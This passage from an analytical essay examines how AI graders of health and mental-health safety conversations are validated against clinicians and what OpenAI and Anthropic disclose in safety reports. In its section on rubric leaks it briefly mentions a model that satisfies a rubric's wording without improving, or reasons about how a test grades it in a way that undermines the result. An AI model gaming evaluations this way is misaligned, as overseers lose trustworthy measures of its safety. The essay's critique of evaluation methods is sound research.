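HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of health conversations, has one of the largest published checks of a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas describe its data as 29,511 cases, each a response judged on one criterion, with a median of two physicians per case. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at a macro F1 of 0.709.

Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, even if one is much rarer. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test that follows the same protocol, defines it as the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels. For each label,

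F1 = 2 × (cases where both gave the label) / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it).

Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A program that always answered "met" would get an F1 of 0.87 for that label and zero for the other, which average to a macro F1 of about 0.44. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. If two physicians each chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed that often, their macro F1 would be about 0.69. This estimate is rough because it pools all the criteria, but it puts the grader's macro F1 of 0.709 close to a physician's.

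In HealthBench's own comparison, agreement between physicians and agreement between the grader and physicians both ranged from 55% to 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. The matching ranges are reassuring but incomplete, because the grader could agree with physicians 55% of the time where physicians agree with each other 75% of the time, and the reverse elsewhere, and still produce the same two ranges. A developer should report both figures side by side for each criterion or type of conversation.

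The check also covers only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, so the physicians' labels give no direct evidence of how accurately the grader applies most of them.

### Checks on psychosis and the Model Spec

The study by Reese and colleagues is closer to OpenAI's mental-health figures. They turned clinical case descriptions of delusions and hallucinations into 16 messages, written as if by the patient, and collected replies from four language models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two raters answered all seven questions for all 64 replies, making 448 judgements each, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

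| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the raters' consensus | 0.75 |
| Qwen with the consensus | 0.68 |
| Kimi with the consensus | 0.56 |
| Majority of the three graders with the consensus | 0.74 |

The 0.80 and the 0.75 aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement between two individual raters and the second measures a grader's agreement with a consensus. Against that consensus, the two raters would average about 0.90, since each matches it wherever they agreed and, on average, in half of the cases where they didn't. The 0.90 is inflated because the raters' own labels went into the consensus.

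To compare Gemini's agreement with a rater to the raters' agreement with each other, Reese and colleagues would need Gemini's kappa with each rater separately. Whenever the raters gave different answers to a yes-or-no question, Gemini must have agreed with exactly one of them, so its average kappa with the individual raters must be within about 0.10 of its 0.75. Whether it did better or worse than a human rater depends on how often it agreed with the rater whose answer was kept after discussion. Reese and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could calculate this.

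Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the overall figures don't show. Gemini's kappa was 1.00 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to professional help, which is easy to see in the text. The three graders' majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion. In one case, a user believed that green shadows were trying to steal their powers, and Llama advised them to create "a physical or metaphysical barrier", a reply the researchers single out as dangerous. A grader used for safety has to catch replies like this one, so the low kappa is a reason to check the question about encouraging delusions separately.

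Clinicians helped write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training. The agreement score of 0.80 shows that two people given guidance could apply the questions consistently. It gives little indication of how often psychiatrists would agree with the raters.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a smaller check for *SpecEval*, in which three paid online raters and three language models labelled the same 60 responses as compliant or non-compliant with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec.

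| Rater | Average kappa with the other two raters | Average kappa with the three graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.173 |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the graders agreed with each human rater at least as well as the other raters did. The comparison is fair in form because it compares individuals with individuals, but the human baseline is so low that beating it means little. With 60 responses, two raters whose labels were unrelated could easily get a kappa as high as 0.25 or as low as −0.25 by chance, so even the highest kappa in the table is barely distinguishable from no agreement beyond chance.

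The researchers attribute the low kappas to the fact that most responses were compliant. That is plausible, because a dominant label lowers kappa, but they don't report how often the raters agreed or how many responses each rater marked as failing. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the raters agreed on nearly everything or some misunderstood the task. A developer could fix this by choosing more responses that are likely to fail.

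### When both labels are defensible

All of these checks require people to choose one label per response. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this forced choice can lead a developer to select the wrong grader when a careful rater would accept either label.

Suppose clinicians consider 60 of 100 responses clearly compliant and 15 clearly non-compliant. They think either label is defensible for the other 25, but when forced to choose, most pick "non-compliant" to be cautious. Grader A also labels those 25 "non-compliant" but passes five of the 15 clear failures. Grader B passes all 25 and makes no mistakes on the clear responses.

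| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the clinicians' majority label | 95 | 75 |
| Gives a label the clinicians would accept | 95 | 100 |
| Clear failures passed | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Compliance percentage | 65% | 85% |

A developer using the standard check would choose grader A, which misses a third of the clear failures. Grader A does better on this check only because of responses where neither label is wrong.

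Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every label they consider reasonable. Leaving aside careless mistakes, which their full model also includes, the relation between the two kinds of answer is

share who choose "non-compliant" = share who accept only "non-compliant" + *f* × share who accept both,

where *f* is the chance that someone who accepts both labels chooses "non-compliant" when forced to pick one.

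A forced-choice label doesn't show whether the clinician would also have accepted the other label. If 40% of clinicians label a response "non-compliant", they could all be sure that it fails, and the other 60% sure that it passes. Or 80% of clinicians may accept either label, with half of them happening to choose "non-compliant", while the other 20% are sure that it passes. In the second case, every clinician would accept a pass. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

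Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as graders of toxic language. Common validation methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by taking multiple acceptable labels into account. The choice of validation method can therefore matter as much as the choice of grader, although the experiment covered only one task and one set of graders, so a gap of this size may not be typical.

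Their model assumes that *f* is the same for every rater. This seems doubtful for clinicians, since a cautious one would probably resolve an ambiguous case differently from a lenient one. A developer can avoid this assumption by giving raters a third option, "either label is defensible", and reporting how often they use it. This would also benefit corrections that rely on human labels, such as prediction-powered inference.

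### How a model can score 97% when clinicians agree on 71-77%

OpenAI's grader labelled 97% of the October model's responses about emotional reliance compliant. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the responses they rated. The two figures would conflict only if clinicians had produced both for the same responses.

If two clinicians each pass 97% of a set of responses, they must agree on at least 94% of it. If they agree on only 74%, their pass rates can average at most 87%. Disagreement between clinicians does not limit a grader's score, since a program that passes every response scores 100%.

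To report a 97% pass rate, the grader must pass at least about 97% of either the good responses or the bad ones, because its overall pass rate can't exceed the larger of those two shares, apart from small chance variation. A grader that was right 85% of the time on both kinds of response would pass 85% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones, so it couldn't give any model more than about 85%.

OpenAI's grader therefore makes errors differently from the clinicians, if the simplest model of their disagreement is right. The table shows what a score of 97% would mean for several hypothetical graders.

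| Good responses passed | Bad responses passed | True compliance if the grader reports 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | Not possible |
| 98% | 20% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% |
| 97% | 97% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

A grader that passes nearly everything couldn't have produced the 50% that OpenAI reported for the August version. The grader can't have passed much more than half of that version's bad responses. For leniency to explain the October version's 97%, the grader would have had to pass a far larger share of that version's bad responses, which could happen if training had taught the model to satisfy the rubric without fixing the problem.

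More likely, the grader applies one reading of the rubric consistently. Suppose a lenient clinician passes 97% of responses, and a strict one, who thinks that warm replies encourage dependence, passes 71%. If the strict clinician passes nothing that the lenient one fails, they agree on 74% of the responses. A grader that copied either clinician exactly would be perfectly consistent, but its compliance percentage would be 97% or 71% depending on which one it copied. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave three graders the same Model Spec, with compliance percentages from 52% to 65%.

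So the 97% doesn't show that clinicians would pass 97% of the responses. They still might, despite the low agreement, because OpenAI's clinicians also rated responses from older models, which may have contained more borderline cases. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 1.9% of the cases in the group with the highest pass rates, compared with 38.5% in the group with the lowest. Part of this difference arises because Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rates from the same labels, but clinicians may well agree more often about the October model's replies than about GPT-4o's.

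OpenAI could test this by having pairs of clinicians label the responses that the grader scored. If they agreed on fewer than 94% of the responses, their average pass rate would have to be below 97%. Agreement above 94% would not confirm the score, because two clinicians can also agree that a response fails.

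## What safety reports disclose and what a credible one would contain

Checks on raters and graders help readers only if developers publish the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish few such results in their current safety documents.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI reports safe completion rates on difficult conversations drawn from production data in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports how often its models responded appropriately in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The table records what each company states in the text accompanying those results.

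| | OpenAI, difficult conversations | Anthropic, suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | Not found | Not found |
| Interval | Not found | A margin for each score |
| What the interval covers | Not found | Not found |
| Grader's identity | Not found | Not found |
| Grader's error rates | Not found | Not found |
| Agreement between human raters | Not found | Not found |
| Changes to grader or test set | General warning that both change over time | General note about "routine evaluation updates" |

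Anthropic explains that a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. It also warns that each risk area has its own rubric, so readers shouldn't compare scores between areas.

Both companies publish some of the missing information for other tests. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for Astra's resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic (2026) gives item counts for several tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 in its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its system cards. The model refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests about elections, and its predecessor refused none. The count shows that the difference is a single request.

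Anthropic also tested Haiku 5.5 on 61 harmful coding requests, running each one ten times, and reports that the model refused 84.3% of them. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the 610 results were independent, and about 9 if the model always responded the same way to a given request. Haiku 5.5 falls between Opus 5.5 (81.0%) and Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%), but with the wider margin that ranking could easily be due to chance.

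Companies often disclose less in the documents that most people read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" without giving a rate. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. That could mean 10 flags instead of 20, which might be luck, or 1,000 instead of 2,000, which is too large a difference to be luck.

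### What Anthropic's error bars cover

In a post about protecting the well-being of Claude's users, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. A chart shows error bars, which Anthropic describes only as 95% confidence intervals. Its Opus 5 card gives a margin beside each score.

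The size of those margins suggests how Anthropic calculated them. The table compares them with the margins a standard formula gives for 50 or 100 independent pass-or-fail conversations. "API" means the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model), and "claude.ai" means it ran with the system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer product.

| Model and setting | Published score | Margin with 50 conversations | Margin with 100 conversations |
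|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, API | 69% ± 9 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Sonnet 5, API | 63% ± 10 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4.8, API | 61% ± 10 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| Fable 5, API | 58% ± 14 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Mythos 5, API | 54% ± 14 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 90% ± 9 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 90% ± 6 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 96% ± 6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | 85% ± 7 | 10.3 | 7.1 |

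All nine published margins match one of the two columns after rounding. The pattern also fits Anthropic's description of its settings. On the API, Anthropic combined results from Opus 5 with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers. On claude.ai, thinking is always on. Anthropic therefore probably used about 50 scenarios and ran each one once per setting, although other designs could produce the same margins.

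If so, the error bars cover the chance variation in a sample of 50 or 100 conversations, but not grader error or disagreement among clinicians. They may also understate the chance variation. If Opus 5 always got the same result on a scenario with and without thinking, the 100 conversations would carry only as much information as 50, and the margin would be 13 points instead of 9.

The margins are still useful for comparing scores. Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the API, but the margin on that difference is about 13 points if the two sets of results are independent, so Anthropic is right to call the two models comparable. The difference between settings is clearer. Opus 5 scored 21 points higher on claude.ai than on the API, with a margin of about 12, and Fable 5 scored 38 points higher. Not knowing which setting a score describes could therefore mislead a reader more than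 confusing two models.

Error bars don't make scores comparable across documents. Anthropic made its graders stricter between reporting API scores of 86% for Opus 4.5 and 69% for Opus 5, so the drop may not mean that Claude got worse. Anthropic also reported 94% for Mythos Preview in April and 54% for Mythos 5 in July. The July results include none of the earlier models, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from the test.

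Anthropic could solve this problem by including one older model in every card. OpenAI did something similar after it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026. It added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the card, so readers can compare the model's results on the old and new tests.

### What researchers ask developers to report

Three of the papers discussed earlier end with advice on reporting. Fiedler gives a checklist of seven points for evaluations that use a language model as the grader:

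1. State what the percentage estimates and whether it is corrected for grader error.
2. Treat a score for one model and a comparison between two as separate tasks.
3. Describe the calibration sample, including its size and whether the models share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and state which sources of randomness they include.
5. Report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
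6. For a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. Make a weaker claim when these figures look bad.

Wan and colleagues focus on the standard for judging behaviour. They ask researchers to describe what they count as harmful, choose a grader that applies the same standard, and check that grader on a small labelled sample. Researchers should also report the grader's prompt, version and cutoff, and consider using more than one grader for comparisons.

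Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to define what they are measuring, confirm that the quantities they compare are comparable, check that the test requests belong in the test, and report the grader's performance separately for each model.

None of these lists includes agreement between human raters. Fiedler's checklist treats the human labels as correct. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to note annotators' relevant expertise, because someone who can't program may not know whether harmful code would work, but they don't ask how often two annotators agree. This omission is the largest gap in the advice when experts dispute the labels.

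The list below combines the three sets of recommendations and adds items, marked "Inferred", that follow from the problems described in earlier sections.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity estimated, including the kind of conversation, the unit counted and the product setting | Two percentages may measure different things | Fiedler; Chouldechova and colleagues |
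| The rubric, with borderline examples | "Compliant" means only that a response met this rubric | Wan and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues |
| The grader's version, prompt and cutoff, and any changes since the last report | Each can move the score while the model stays the same | Wan and colleagues; changes inferred |
| Numbers of conversations, responses and human labels, and how often raters and grader used each label | Readers can calculate intervals and kappa for themselves | Fiedler for the calibration sample; the rest inferred |
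| Agreement between qualified raters, with an interval | It shows how many labels may be in dispute | Inferred |
| The grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals | Unequal errors can create or hide an improvement | Fiedler; Chouldechova and colleagues |
| A paired interval for the change | Separate intervals can make a real change look like chance | Fiedler |
| Compliance under a strict and a lenient rule for disputed labels | A single percentage hides how the developer settled them | Inferred |
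| Results under a second grader | The conclusion may depend on the first one | Wan and colleagues |

The first item includes the choice of test requests, because a model can lose points for answering harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test labels harmful. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven cases were borderline and two weren't violations. A model that answered all ten would score zero on compliance despite clearly breaking the policy only once.

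Readers need the rubric most where clinicians disagree about good practice. Anthropic's experts criticised Opus 5 for sometimes giving harm-reduction advice to users who self-harm, an approach Anthropic calls "clinically contested". Anthropic doesn't say alongside the results whether the grader fails a conversation for such advice. Some qualified clinicians would score Opus 5 above 69% if the grader does, and others would score it below 69% if the grader doesn't.

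A grader's overall accuracy is no substitute for its sensitivity and specificity. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each misbehave in half of their responses, and the grader correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. But it reports failure rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good responses.

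Safety graders do make unequal errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Wan and colleagues' annotator labelled 22 responses from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3 as harmful. One widely used classifier caught 17 of the 22 but only 10 of the 26, so its specificity was 0.77 for Llama-2 and 0.38 for Llama-3. Most of the Llama-3 responses it missed were answers to requests for misinformation.

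This classifier rated Llama-3 the safer model, and someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to doubt them. Because there are so few harmful responses, the 39-point gap in specificity has a margin of error of about 26 points, but even this rough estimate shows that the comparison is unreliable.

A second grader is a cheaper but weaker check. It should come from a different developer, because graders may favour responses from their own model, a bias that Chouldechova and colleagues also cite. Anthropic says only that "another Claude model" graded Claude's answers in its test of political even-handedness. Two graders can agree and still be wrong, as when both of Fiedler's graders picked the wrong model in biology. Disagreement is more informative, because the developer learns which responses people should read.

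### The October 2025 self-harm claim as a test case

OpenAI's claim that compliance in difficult self-harm conversations rose from 77% to 91% can be used to test the list. OpenAI could fill in the table as a form.

| What to disclose | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Compliance with desired behaviour in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | How many responses each score includes per conversation |
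| Rubric | An outline of the desired behaviour | The criteria that the grader applied |
| Grader | That the evaluation was automated and new | Model, version, prompt and cutoff |
| Counts and label frequencies | More than 1,000 conversations; 630 responses rated by clinicians | Exact number of conversations; how often clinicians used each label |
| Human agreement | 71–77% across three areas | Figure for self-harm; number of raters per response; interval |
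| Sensitivity and specificity | Nothing | Both figures for both versions |
| Change between versions | 77% and 91% | Paired interval, or the number of conversations whose label changed |
| Strict and lenient rates | Nothing | Both rates for both versions |
| Second grader | Nothing | Scores for both versions |

The clinicians' own result can't fill the last row, because its baseline is GPT-4o.

OpenAI could complete much of the form from its existing records. It knows how many conversations it used, which grader labelled them and how many labels changed between versions. It must also have the clinicians' individual labels, because it calculated their agreement. The grader's error rates and the strict and lenient rates would require more work from clinicians, unless they have already labelled the same responses as the grader.

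If OpenAI could add only one row, it should be sensitivity and specificity, because unequal grader errors are the main threat to the 14-point gain. Next would be the strict and lenient rates, which would show whether the gain holds for clinicians with different standards. The 71–77% agreement suggests that such clinicians exist.

### The cost of disclosure

A developer can report counts, label frequencies, the grader's prompt and the paired interval with almost no extra work, because it already has the data. Adding a second grader takes some computing time. A developer may object that clinicians are expensive and that it releases new models every few months, but this applies only to the items that require clinicians.

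Labeling only a sample of the responses that the grader passed can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose OpenAI tested each version on exactly 1,000 conversations. Its grader would have failed 90 of the October version's responses and 230 of the August version's. Clinicians could label all of these, plus a random 200 of the passed responses from each version. That makes 720 responses, or 1,440 labels if two clinicians rate each one. OpenAI's clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses for the October announcement.

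Suppose the clinicians confirm 72 of the October version's 90 failures and find four more among the 200 passed responses they checked. That rate implies about 18 missed failures among all 910 responses the grader passed, so true compliance is about 91%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 if clinicians had labelled 290 responses chosen at random. The grader's specificity could still be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.91, but readers could rule out a value as low as 0.2.

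A small developer might not be able to afford even this. Following Fiedler's last point, it could make a weaker claim instead. A company with no human labels can still report that its grader passed more responses from the new model than from the old one, but it shouldn't claim that the new model is safer.

Disclosure can become harder the longer a developer waits. Chouldechova and colleagues found that evaluators often can't fix a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records of the experiment. A developer should therefore save every response and label when it runs the test, even if it publishes only totals.

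### Leaks into training and misuse

Developers also have reasons to keep rubrics private. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models partly on public web pages, so a published rubric could end up in the training data. A model might then learn to satisfy the rubric's wording without becoming more helpful. OpenAI already watches for a related problem, in which a model reasons about how a test will grade it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

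This is a good reason to keep the test conversations private, but a weaker reason to withhold the rubric. The developer can train its model towards the rubric whether or not it is published, so withholding it prevents only outsiders from checking whether the model has learned to satisfy the criteria without helping users. OpenAI has accepted the risk in at least one case, by releasing MentalHealthBench openly.

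A developer can also measure how well training carries over to new prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an attacker model it hadn't used to generate training data, to find out whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. For mental health, clinicians could write new conversations after training ends, and the developer could report those scores separately. If a model scored 95% on the familiar conversations and 75% on equally difficult new ones, the 75% would be the better estimate of how it handles conversations it hasn't seen.

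Misuse is a more serious concern for some rubrics. One fault Anthropic found in Opus 5 was that it explained its refusals too thoroughly. When the model declined to help with coordinated fake posts on social media, its explanation could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect them. A rubric that lists exactly which details make an answer about weapons dangerous could similarly help people who want to cause harm.

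In such cases, the developer can publish a summary and show the full rubric to an outside reviewer. But the reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the rest of the list, since a grader's specificity or a kappa wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. It applies much less to criteria such as whether a reply to someone in crisis mentions real-world help. Wan and colleagues plan to release their model responses, labels and graders' verdicts for research use with a content warning, although some of the responses are harmful.

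### Readers who misread uncertainty

The last objection is that more numbers would confuse people. A journalist who sees that compliance is 66% under a strict rule and 92% under a lenient one might report only the lower figure, or conclude that the company has no idea how safe its model is. Other readers might assume that a 95% interval accounts for every possible error.

Simple figures also mislead readers, though, as heise online's misreading of OpenAI's "65-80%" claim shows. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, says the model's 30-point lead over Opus 4.6 was "driven by updated graders". But Anthropic used the updated graders for both models, so the update alone doesn't explain the lead. A clear statement of what had changed might have prevented the mistake.

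Developers can reduce confusion by putting the full list in an appendix and summarising it in a few sentences. OpenAI's self-harm claim might then read as follows, with the blanks filled in:

"We tested both versions on ___ difficult conversations. Our grader passed 77% of the August version's responses and 91% of the October version's. Clinicians labelled ___ of the same responses and found an improvement of ___ points, with a 95% interval from ___ to ___. Two clinicians disagreed on ___% of the responses. If we count a response as compliant only when both passed it, compliance rose from ___% to ___%."

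No one seems to have tested whether readers would understand this version better, and the three papers with reporting advice don't include such a test. Readers would at least learn that clinicians had checked the grader and how often the clinicians disagreed.

A developer that publishes this information may still look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic's 69% ± 9 sounds less impressive than OpenAI's "significantly safer", even though it is far more informative. I think this is the strongest reason for companies to adopt a common form, because a blank entry would then be as visible as a low score.
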